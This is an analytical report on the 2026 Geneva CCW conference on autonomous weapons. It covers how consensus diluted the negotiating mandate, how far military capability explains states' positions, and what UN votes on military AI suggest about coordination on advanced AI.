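| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
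| Peru | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states replied that negotiators should settle the remaining questions instead of repeating the old discussion.

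It was odd to argue for the plan on grounds of speed, because it allowed three years for a first version even though the expert group had already spent three years agreeing on the elements.

Britain, France and Germany were prepared to negotiate without settling the legal form first. According to Politico, as summarised by Stanciuc, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the states resisting binding rules, along with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel. Britain's two positions are compatible, since a government can enter negotiations intending to argue for a non-binding declaration.

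Supporters of a protocol were in the majority. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed the two-year plan early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year plan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

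### Thursday evening to Saturday morning

By Thursday evening the main parts of the two-year plan were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording that someone has not accepted. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate, so the change would have sent the group back to its old task. Another was to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". By then the draft also described the main purpose as clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

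On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, because the CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols attached. By then negotiators were also considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

The treaty supporters gave up more during the night. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about 2:00 a.m., the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m.,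 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The other delegations had no way to check whether this was true. It may have been a bargaining tactic, since a diplomat who says he cannot make concessions leaves others to make them.

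### What the conference adopted

The conference endorsed the elements in the September report and gave the expert group a two-year mandate to build on them. The group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without prejudging its nature. The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states can put them into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing, so it can propose new rules but doesn't have to.

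The group's report will recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, but the parties will make the decision. The group must adopt its report by consensus, so any party can block a recommendation for a protocol at that stage. Any party can also block the protocol itself when the parties meet.

In 2027 the group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting on 10 to 12 November. The group will meet for another ten days in 2028 and report to that year's annual meeting. That gives it 20 days to write an instrument, fewer than it needed for the elements alone. The conference did add one full-time post to the small UN unit that supports the convention.

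The mandate still goes further than the one from 2023, which asked only for elements, and the verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. Unlike that committee, however, the Geneva group doesn't know what kind of document it is writing.

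### How consensus produced this result

The table orders the possible outcomes by how far they commit states to a treaty and shows roughly which states asked for each.

| Step | Outcome | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No further work | No state openly |
| 1 | Discuss | Russia and India, in September |
| 2 | Elaborate an instrument, form open | Closest to the United States, which wanted it to be non-binding |
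| 3 | Negotiate an instrument, form open | Britain, France and Germany |
| 4 | Negotiate a binding protocol | Peru, the seven states and, early in the week, most others |

Suppose that each state $i$ has a highest step $h_i$ and a lowest step $l_i$ that it would accept in preference to leaving with no decision. Step $x$ can then pass by consensus only if

$$\max_i l_i \le x \le \min_i h_i$$

The most reluctant state sets the upper limit on the outcome, no matter how many others would go further. Russia had asked for discussions, which is step 1. At 2:00 it refused a text at step 3, and later that night it accepted one at step 2, so step 2 was apparently the most it would accept. Brazil had said in September that just continuing the old discussions would be unacceptable. If it meant that, step 2 was also the least Brazil would accept, and so the only outcome both states could agree to.

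The campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Judging by that count, most parties would have accepted step 3 or 4, and a majority vote would have produced that result. The need for consensus therefore lowered the result by one or two steps.

The numbers make Russia's limit look more certain than it is. The 2:00 text contained both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30, so nobody outside the room can tell whether Russia would have accepted one without the other. The US position is even less clear, because Russia's refusal meant that the United States never had to decide on its own whether to accept the 2:00 text. Jurist blames both governments for the outcome, which fits their stated positions, but only Russia is reported to have refused the last text that contained "negotiate".

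A single scale also leaves out time and the content of the instrument. A detailed declaration could change more than a protocol that only repeated existing law. The United States accepted two years instead of five, and an instrument that could still become binding, so on those points it moved further than its place on the scale suggests. States may also rank the steps differently. A government that fears a treaty might prefer negotiating a declaration to elaborating a text that could later become a protocol.

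### Why opponents accepted more than nothing

Russia and the United States could have let the mandate lapse, which would have ended the CCW's work on the subject. The new mandate poses little risk to them, because any future step towards a treaty in the CCW still needs their consent. Russia would also have taken the blame alone if it had blocked all further work, because most opponents of a treaty, including the United States, were at least willing to keep working on an instrument.

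They also had reason to worry that the subject would move to another forum. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Two weeks later the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW. Pakistan told the conference on its second day that the convention's credibility depended on the decision. If the conference had produced nothing, governments that wanted to take the talks elsewhere could easily have argued for doing so.

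The history of cluster munitions supports this explanation. In November 2006 a CCW Review Conference declined to negotiate on these weapons, and three months later Norway brought interested states together in Oslo to start work on a treaty outside the CCW. In June 2007 the United States, which had opposed negotiations, said it would support them in the CCW. By that November the CCW's parties had agreed to "negotiate a proposal". Some reluctant governments seem to have become more willing to negotiate in the CCW, where they had a veto, because they faced the prospect of a treaty they couldn't block.

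The threat to move the talks to another forum was weaker in 2026 than in 2007. Herlofson doesn't speak for the Norwegian government, and many of the states that wanted a treaty had repeatedly said they preferred the CCW. This may be why opponents conceded only "elaborate", when in 2007 they had accepted "negotiate". The threat may still have had some effect. Russia let two meetings fail the week before, when no one was threatening to move the review of the mines protocol to another forum, though it may simply have cared less about those meetings.

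Treaty supporters had their own reasons to compromise. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Accepting the compromise kept the September elements in use and every major military power in the talks. But it also made it harder to leave the talks before 2028, since reluctant governments can now say the group deserves a chance to finish.

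### Three ways around the veto

Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, 65 of the 128, can call a special conference to consider a new protocol, and there are probably enough treaty supporters to do so. All states may participate fully, including those outside the convention, such as Egypt and Nigeria.

Article 8 gets around a refusal to start negotiating, but opponents could probably still block the adoption of a protocol. The article requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as states adopted the convention in 1980, which was by consensus, and opponents would certainly cite this. Inviting every state would also bring in Iran and North Korea, which could then object as well. Supporters could propose a voting rule, but they would first have to get it into the conference's rules of procedure, and the November conference couldn't adopt any.

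The consensus rule rests on custom as much as law. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". If so, the parties could in principle treat it as an aspiration again. But a government that broke with the custom would weaken its own protection in later disputes, and some treaty supporters may value that protection.

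A majority of states can adopt a treaty in the UN General Assembly even if a few object, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Within a week, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

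However, the Arms Trade Treaty's supporters had a finished treaty, while supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have only a set of elements. Not all of the 163 states that voted for October's resolution would support negotiating outside the CCW, since that resolution left the negotiating to the CCW. Adopting a treaty by vote can also do little to bind the major exporters. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but later said it would not ratify it, and Russia never signed. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a state that abstains at first may still join later.

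A group of willing governments can negotiate a stand-alone treaty, as others did on landmines and cluster munitions. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the cluster munitions treaty in Dublin, 15 months after the first meeting in Oslo. Such a group can choose its own voting rules and leave out states that only want to weaken the text, so this is the most likely way to get a ban on weapons that target people.

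It also needs a government willing to lead, host meetings and pay for them. The United States, Russia, India and Israel would probably stay away, and some supporters of a treaty might too. Pakistan, for example, wants a treaty, but it never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties, and it might not give up weapons that India could keep. France and Germany, which have tried to keep every party in the same talks, would have to decide whether to join talks without the United States.

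A stand-alone treaty could also make agreement in the CCW harder. After the cluster munitions treaty opened for signature, the CCW continued to negotiate a weaker protocol that the United States, Russia, China and India could support. In 2011 around fifty states, most of them members of the stronger treaty, refused to accept the protocol, so the main owners of cluster munitions came under no new legal limits. The treaty's members may have been right to protect their standard, but states that negotiate an autonomous weapons treaty outside the CCW could face the same choice between accepting a weaker protocol and blocking it.

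### The verdicts

Julian Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, Jurist reported. They said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

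The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but thought the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiating had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Andreas Ziegler, a law professor at Lausanne, wrote of a "minimal consensus" in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

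The officials and the campaigners mostly agree on the facts but judge the mandate against different alternatives. It improves on the 2023 mandate but is a defeat for the states that wanted a protocol. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. That is a fair defence if the two years produce something the main military powers would not otherwise have accepted. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute described the risk if they don't. She told NPR that some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy to buy or build, so they are likely to spread while governments talk.

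## Do positions follow military capability, or something else?

States' positions on autonomous weapons only partly follow their military capability. The simplest explanation of the divide is that states able to build or buy these weapons oppose binding limits because they would lose the most, while other states favour rules that would restrict them little and might restrain a stronger neighbour. The United States and Russia fit this explanation well. But Germany and France, which have two of the world's ten largest military budgets, were ready to negotiate in November, and Burundi has voted against even a mild General Assembly resolution.

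### Measuring capability

Military spending is the easiest measure to compare. SIPRI (2026) ranks the forty largest spenders of 2025, but its totals cover far more than autonomous weapons. The United States put $23.8 billion into two classes of nuclear-powered submarine that year, twice Pakistan's entire military spending. SIPRI also counts military aid as the donor's spending. American spending fell by 7.5%, mainly because the United States gave less military aid to other countries, so the fall is weak evidence of what American forces could do.

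Counting autonomous weapons would be a more direct measure, but the count would depend on what governments and manufacturers disclose. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, and warns that public information on how these weapons choose targets is often vague.

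Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe Turkey's Kargu-2 as a leading example of a munition that can find and attack individual people without an operator. But its manufacturer's chief executive says it cannot select a target and attack until an operator pushes a button, according to *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023). Depending on which account a researcher believes, Turkey has either one of the most advanced autonomous weapons or a drone that needs human approval.

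Arms exports show which governments have sales to protect, but they leave out weapons that a state builds for itself or buys abroad. AI capacity, meaning a country's researchers, computer chips and data, is mostly civilian, and an army may fail to use it. Russia is the third-largest military spender, yet observers cited by Bode and colleagues saw little use of AI in its forces early in the invasion of Ukraine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that Russia's Lancet munition nevertheless tracks targets by itself, using a small computer from the American company Nvidia. A state can evidently field such weapons without a strong AI industry of its own.

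The United States and China rank high on all the measures, but the rank of some other countries depends on the measure used. Turkey, for example, is only 18th in spending but has a prominent drone industry.

### The fifteen largest spenders

The fifteen largest military spenders all belong to the CCW and together account for 80% of world military spending. The table classifies each state by what it had said or signed by November 2026. "Supports" means the state has called for binding rules. "Open" means it was ready to negotiate an instrument that could be binding. "Resists" means it refused negotiations or opposed binding rules, according to the state itself or diplomats at the conference.

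| State | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Binding instrument | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | Resists | Proposed a non-binding instrument |
| China | 336 | Supports, narrowly | Proposed a legal ban in 2022, silent on it since |
| Russia | 190 | Resists | Refused to negotiate |
| Germany | 114 | Open | Signed Brazil's statement |
| India | 92.1 | Unclear | Asked for further deliberation |
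| Britain | 89.0 | Resists | Named by diplomats as opposing binding rules |
| Ukraine | 84.1 | Unclear | Joined neither Brazil's statement nor the American draft |
| Saudi Arabia | 83.2 | Unclear | Abstained in the General Assembly |
| France | 68.0 | Open | Wanted a partly binding document |
| Japan | 62.2 | Resists | Joined the American draft, named by diplomats |
| Israel | 48.3 | Resists | Named by diplomats |
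| Italy | 48.1 | Open | Signed Brazil's statement |
| South Korea | 47.8 | Resists | Joined the American draft, named by diplomats |
| Poland | 46.8 | Unclear | Joined the American draft, abstained in the Assembly |
| Spain | 40.2 | Open | Signed Brazil's statement |

Only one of the fifteen states, China, has called for binding rules (7%). If "open" states also count as supporters, the total rises to five (33%).

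For the other 113 parties, campaigners' totals give a rough comparison. Automated Decision Research had counted 130 supporters of a binding instrument by September 2026, including states outside the CCW. There are 67 such states. Even if all 67 were on the list, at least 63 supporters would be CCW parties, and even if five of those were top spenders, 58 would be left:

$$130 - 67 - 5 = 58, \qquad \frac{58}{113} \approx 51\%$$

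The true share is probably higher. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that met the wider definition, meaning they supported a binding instrument or were open to one. If all 98 are CCW parties and include the same five top spenders, 93 of the other 113 parties meet it.

| What counts as support | Fifteen largest spenders | Other CCW parties |
|---|---|---|
| Has called for binding rules | 1 of 15 (7%) | At least 58 of 113 (51%) |
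| Has called for them or is open to them | 5 of 15 (33%) | 93 of 113 (82%) |
| The same, with all unclear states counted as open | 9 of 15 (60%) | 89 of 113 (79%) |
| Signed Brazil's statement in September 2025 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 35 of 113 (31%) |

Counting "open" states raises both rates and leaves the gap at well over 40 percentage points. The unclear states could affect the gap more, shrinking it to 19 points if India, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland all turned out to be open. With only fifteen states, each one changes their rate by almost seven points. Britain could also count as open, since it was willing to negotiate before the legal form was settled.

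The last row is the most reliable, because the statement Brazil read in September 2025 names its signatories. It measures readiness to negotiate, on which the largest spenders hardly differed from everyone else. A year later, the monitor had found 70 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the draft. If the same four top spenders were still the only ones among them, the share of other parties ready to negotiate had grown from 31% to 58%. Much of that growth came from African states that took a position together, so it does not represent dozens of separate decisions.

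Support for Brazil's statement doesn't rise or fall steadily with military spending, either. Ten of the next 25 spenders signed it: Belgium, Brazil, Colombia, Denmark, Finland, Mexico, Norway, Pakistan, Sweden and Switzerland. That is nearly half of the CCW parties in that group. Of the roughly 90 parties that spend less, 25 signed (about 27%), much the same rate as among the top fifteen. Many small states probably had no delegate following the subject, so their absence is better evidence of staffing than of their views on weapons.

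Military spending is a much better predictor of which states speak than of which positions they take. The monitor named 25 countries that made at least five contributions to the expert group's March 2026 session. They included 10 of the top 15 spenders (67%) and 15 of the other 113 parties (13%). Germany and China were not among the 25.

The six states in the table that resist binding rules account for 48% of world military spending, but most of that is American. The other five spend $437 billion, less than the $606 billion spent by China and the four open states. The link between military spending and resistance to binding rules therefore depends largely on the United States.

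### Rosendorf's study

Ondřej Rosendorf's *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021) is the main statistical test of this question. It compares national positions at a time when some 30 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban. His theory is that states prefer to ban a weapon in advance when they lack the capacity or the incentive to develop it. As the theory predicts, states with more financial and technological capacity were less likely to support a ban.

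Factors other than capacity also predicted whether a state supported a ban. States with a strong humanitarian orientation were more likely to support one, as were states with long involvement in particular arms control agreements. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to do so than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. According to a passage from his conclusion that readers shared and Altmetric collected, Rosendorf expected Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States to be very hard to win over if campaigners insisted on prohibition. All four states still resist binding rules.

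The study compares different states at one moment, so it can't show what happens when a particular state becomes more capable. Rich states also differ from poor ones in their alliances, diplomats and regions, and a statistical model can only adjust for differences the researcher has measured. The study's outcome was support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which is a stronger commitment than openness to a binding instrument. Many European democracies that didn't want the ban have since accepted negotiations, so Rosendorf's finding about regimes may not hold for the positions of 2026.

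*Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018), a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, tried to predict the outcome of the talks. It estimated states' preferences from their documents and applied the median voter theorem, under which a majority vote tends to produce the outcome preferred by the voter in the middle. It predicted a moderately binding mix of prohibition and regulation, such as a framework convention or a moratorium.

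That method suits the General Assembly better than the CCW, where the most reluctant party has more influence than the one in the middle. The prediction may still be a fair guide to what a majority would adopt.

### Similar weapons, different arguments

Bode and colleagues compared China, Russia and the United States, drawing on each country's speeches in the expert group, military strategies and weapons programmes. Some of the researchers had also observed the talks. All three states were developing weapons that need less human involvement and were sceptical of global regulation.

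But states with similar programmes took different positions on new rules. Bode and colleagues trace this to how each government sees its rivals. China worried that a technologically superior power would use autonomous weapons to dominate others, and a ban might hold that power back. Russia wanted to modernise its forces freely and be treated as a great power, while the United States wanted to keep its military lead.

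This suggests that capability may limit what a state will accept without determining how it argues. The comparison can't prove this, because all three countries are highly capable. Finding out whether capability matters at all would also require studying weaker states.

Bode and colleagues also argue that armed forces create standards through repeated practice, even when no diplomat has agreed to them. Decades of automated air defence, for example, have left operators with less time and information to check the machine's output. The United States presents existing air defences as models of acceptable human involvement. If governments mostly defend what they already use, the weapons now in service should predict their positions better than total military spending does.

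### Allies and neighbours

A state can be allied with the United States and still support negotiations. Half of NATO's 32 members signed Brazil's statement in September 2025, compared with 24% of the other CCW parties (23 of 96). But all ten states that joined the American draft articles are American allies. Alliance with the United States therefore helps explain which states joined the draft, but not why most allies didn't.

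Regional ties also explain some of the positions. The four top spenders that signed Brazil's statement all belong to the European Union, and three of them had already written proposals together. African states took their position as a group. Governments that consult each other regularly may reach similar views, or a few active ones may persuade the others, and the lists of signatories would look the same either way. The EU does not impose a common position, however, since only 14 of its 27 members signed.

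States with threatening neighbours take different positions. Poland and the Baltic states joined the American draft, but Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, signed Brazil's statement. Japan and South Korea resist binding rules, while Pakistan, which also has a nuclear-armed rival, wants a treaty.

Pakistan's position may reflect its strength relative to India, which spends nearly eight times as much on its military. A treaty that bound both would probably restrain India more. Algeria's position is harder to explain this way. According to SIPRI, Algeria spends four times as much as Morocco, its opponent in a long and worsening dispute over Western Sahara. Algeria still called for a binding instrument in 2025.

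### Earlier treaties

Membership of the 2008 convention on cluster munitions separates the fifteen largest spenders by position better than anything else considered here. Six belong to it: Germany, Britain, France, Japan, Italy and Spain. All of these except Britain and Japan signed Brazil's statement, and none of the other nine spenders did. Britain and Japan both joined the American draft.

The pattern agrees with Rosendorf's finding about involvement in arms control. It extends well beyond the large spenders, since 35 of the 39 CCW parties that signed belong to the cluster munitions convention. Brazil, Finland, Kazakhstan and Pakistan are the exceptions. We would expect some overlap anyway, because more than half of the world's states have joined the convention.

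Membership of the 1997 landmine treaty matches states' positions slightly less well. The same four large spenders belong to it, but so do Britain, Japan and Ukraine, although Ukraine has tried to suspend its membership. None of the fifteen belongs to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but many of the most committed supporters of new law do. Of the seven states that proposed an autonomous weapons protocol in October 2026, all except Belgium and Brazil had joined the nuclear ban treaty by 2025.

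The effect of treaty membership is harder to establish. Having implemented one weapons ban may make a government more willing to accept another, because its lawyers and officials know how to apply a ban and its armed forces have learned to operate under one. Or the same political outlook may lead it to support both. Membership isn't simply a sign of military weakness, though, since Germany, France, Italy and Spain all destroyed their own stocks of cluster munitions.

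### Arms makers and public opinion

*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) describes the two leading opponents, the US and Russia, as major arms producers, but France, Germany, Italy and Spain are also major arms exporters. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) notes that some of the states ready to negotiate have a declared military interest in autonomous weapons. An arms industry may therefore affect what a government wants in a treaty more than whether it will negotiate. A narrow prohibition would leave most of its companies' products legal, and common rules might help European firms compete with less restricted rivals.

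Buyers such as the African parties have interests as well, and a measure of arms exports would miss them entirely.

Public opinion does not explain the divide well. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal advice to fully autonomous killing. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country, including five that signed Brazil's statement (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain) and three that did not (Britain, China and the United States).

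Other attitudes might explain some of the public's support. People who saw AI as beneficial or held more hawkish views on the use of force were more supportive of military AI in general. In Europe, so were people who distrusted Russia. But Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that support in American experiments depended on the context. That would give a government considerable room to lead public opinion instead of following it.

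### States that do not fit

Belgium is an exception among states with growing armed forces. Its military spending rose by 59% in 2025, the largest increase among the forty biggest spenders, yet it co-sponsored the October 2026 proposal for a protocol. Spain raised its spending by 50%, Norway by 49% and Denmark by 46%, and all three signed Brazil's statement. Much of this money will buy ordinary equipment, so the increases don't prove that these states will soon have autonomous weapons. But these cases show that a government can rearm quickly and still accept talks on limits.

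The three Baltic states are exceptions in the other direction, because none is among the forty largest military spenders and all joined the American draft. Estonia looks less unusual if capability is measured by weapons instead of spending. The Estonian company Milrem makes the THeMIS, an uncrewed ground vehicle that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe as capable of autonomous targeting. Although Estonia's army is small, its industry has a stake in the rules.

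The weak states that have voted no in the General Assembly mostly have close ties to Russia. Belarus is Russia's ally. North Korea began voting no in 2024, after it had signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia. Mali and Niger, whose military governments were turning to Russia for help, voted no in 2023 but yes in 2025, so dependence on Russia didn't determine every vote. None of these changes looks like a response to gaining or losing autonomous weapons.

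The United States switched to voting against the Assembly's resolution in 2025, after a change of government. This is the clearest case of a position changing while military capability stayed much the same. Argentina, which also had a new government, was abstaining on autonomous weapons by 2025. Domestic politics explains both countries' positions better than technology does.

The American change was limited, however. The United States opposed a binding treaty and wanted the work to stay in the CCW both before and after it. Capability may explain why those positions held, while the government in office decides how much unwelcome wording to accept. France moved further, from rejecting any new law to accepting a partly binding document, even though its spending had grown and it was no less able to build such weapons.

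### When support costs little

A state's public position may also be a poor guide to what it would do if a treaty were likely. Suppose that a government gains goodwill worth $r$ by supporting a treaty, that being bound would cost it $c$, and that its support will lead to its being bound with probability $p$. It gains from supporting the treaty if

$$r > pc$$

If the goodwill is worth 1 and the limits would mean a loss of 20, the government should oppose a treaty when $p$ is 10%, because the expected loss is 2. When $p$ is 2%, the expected loss is only 0.4, so it should support the same treaty. In the CCW, $p$ is low for most capable states because Russia will probably block a protocol and any state can decline to join one. Some of these states can therefore support negotiations at little risk, which would weaken the link between capability and stated positions.

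By this reasoning, open opposition is more informative than support. Japan, for example, loses some goodwill by resisting rules that Russia would probably block anyway. It may strongly dislike the rules, or it may value American approval more than that goodwill. A silent state reveals less than an open opponent or a supporter, because it can let Russia take the blame for blocking the rules.

Some states' support for a ban is more than talk. Austria and Brazil have put years of diplomatic work into autonomous weapons, and members of the cluster munitions convention have shown that they will make sacrifices for a ban. Pakistan's support is harder to judge because, with India resisting a ban, Pakistan may never have to act on it.

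Military capability may show more clearly in the content of the rules states propose. Russia, China and India all define the weapons narrowly, and the prohibition France and Germany proposed in 2022 was also narrow. Sri Lanka, Palestine and the Holy See asked most clearly in 2026 for a ban on weapons that target people, and none of them is among the forty largest military spenders. A capable state can easily call for a "binding instrument" if it expects to shape how the weapons are defined.

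Secrecy may also explain why capable states hold back from a ban. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019), a paper on restricting technologies before they exist, argues that states hide their progress to stop others from copying it, and so cannot tell how far ahead or behind they are. By the time they find out, the technology has usually begun to appear. On this view, two rivals might both prefer a ban but not propose one, because each fears the other is ahead. Information about loitering munitions is vague, which makes this plausible, but secrecy doesn't explain why Germany and Britain take different positions despite facing much the same uncertainty.

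### What would separate these explanations

If capability alone decided positions, support for a treaty should have fallen as the weapons spread. A 2019 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists predicted that only the most advanced armed forces would use autonomous weapons for some time. Loitering munitions have since spread widely, and support for new law has grown. But support might have grown even faster without the new weapons, so the trend doesn't show whether capability affects positions.

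A better test would follow individual states. Suppose that six out of ten states support a treaty before they acquire an autonomous weapon and four do afterwards. Over the same years, support among ten similar states without the weapon rises from five to seven. The estimated effect of acquiring it is then

$$(4 - 6) - (7 - 5) = -4$$

or four fewer supporters in every ten. Looking only at the first group would suggest a loss of two. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if states buy such weapons because a neighbour has begun to threaten them. It also needs reliable dates for when each state acquired the weapon, and these are exactly what governments keep vague.

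Talks outside the CCW would be a different test, because no state could rely on Russia's veto. If capability matters most, France and Germany are likely to stay away or demand exceptions for the weapons they are developing. If experience with earlier bans matters more, they are likely to join, as they did with cluster munitions. If alliances matter more, they are likely to wait for the United States. Ratifications and cancelled weapons programmes would be stronger evidence than signatures, because both require a government to give something up.

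The expert group's next sessions may offer some evidence sooner. The group has to write an instrument by 2028, so governments will have to say which weapons it should cover and how strictly it should regulate them. If militarily capable states that say they are open to binding rules keep proposing definitions that exclude their own weapons, capability will have mattered more than their stated positions suggest.

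## What do these talks suggest about coordination on advanced AI?

The divisions between states at the Geneva talks only partly match their divisions on other AI questions, so the talks are a limited guide to coordination on advanced AI. In 2025 the United States, Russia and Israel voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, military AI and AI in nuclear command. Britain and France voted against only the one on nuclear command. On civilian AI, Russia has sponsored its own resolution, which the United States and the European Union have opposed.

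### How states voted on other military AI

The resolution on military AI in general set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The First Committee approved the resolution by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. In the other new text, the Assembly demanded that people keep control of nuclear command, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to launch. The committee approved that text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9.

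The table shows votes in the full Assembly for the first two subjects and in the committee for nuclear command, where the UN record names every state. For military AI, "yes" means the UN summary does not list the state as opposing or abstaining.

| States | Autonomous weapons | Military AI | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi | No | No | No |
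| Britain, France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany, India, Japan, South Korea | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| China, Poland, Turkey | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| Belarus | No | Abstained | Abstained |
| Iran, Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| Argentina | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns are similar. Military AI received exactly three more yes votes than autonomous weapons, so China, Poland and Turkey probably account for the whole difference. China may have found the military AI text easier to support because it only arranged more talks.

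States divided differently over nuclear command. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six opposed the text, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. No NATO member voted for it, although 16 of them had said two months earlier that they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Having nuclear weapons, or relying on an ally's, predicts this vote much better than military spending predicts positions in Geneva.

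Some of the resolution's opponents accept the principle behind it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle. These governments may have objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals, or to how much of the command system the resolution covered. Belgium, Canada and Japan supported one of its operative paragraphs but abstained on the resolution as a whole. A vote against a resolution on AI is therefore weak evidence that a government rejects every rule in it.

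Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted for a UN text on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025. The American delegation said the 2025 text risked leading to a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Only North Korea and Russia had opposed the 2024 text, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

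That objection would apply at least as strongly to rules on civilian AI, so it is better evidence about frontier AI than most of what American diplomats have said in Geneva. But some of the American opposition has little to do with AI. In October 2026 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which the committee had adopted without a vote in each of the previous four years, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

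India voted for the military AI text but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, according to *India’s Explanations of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025). The Geneva group's September report avoided this problem by referring only to the law that applies in armed conflict. Civilian AI has no equivalent body of law that nearly all states accept.

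### Voluntary pledges on military AI

Governments have also made pledges that need no ratification at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. A similar number of states endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among the 35.

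The fall in endorsements is evidence against the idea that voluntary pledges gradually attract more states. It does not prove that governments turned against responsible use of military AI, because the three documents differed. The two countries with the most advanced AI both endorsed the first document, but neither endorsed the third in 2026.

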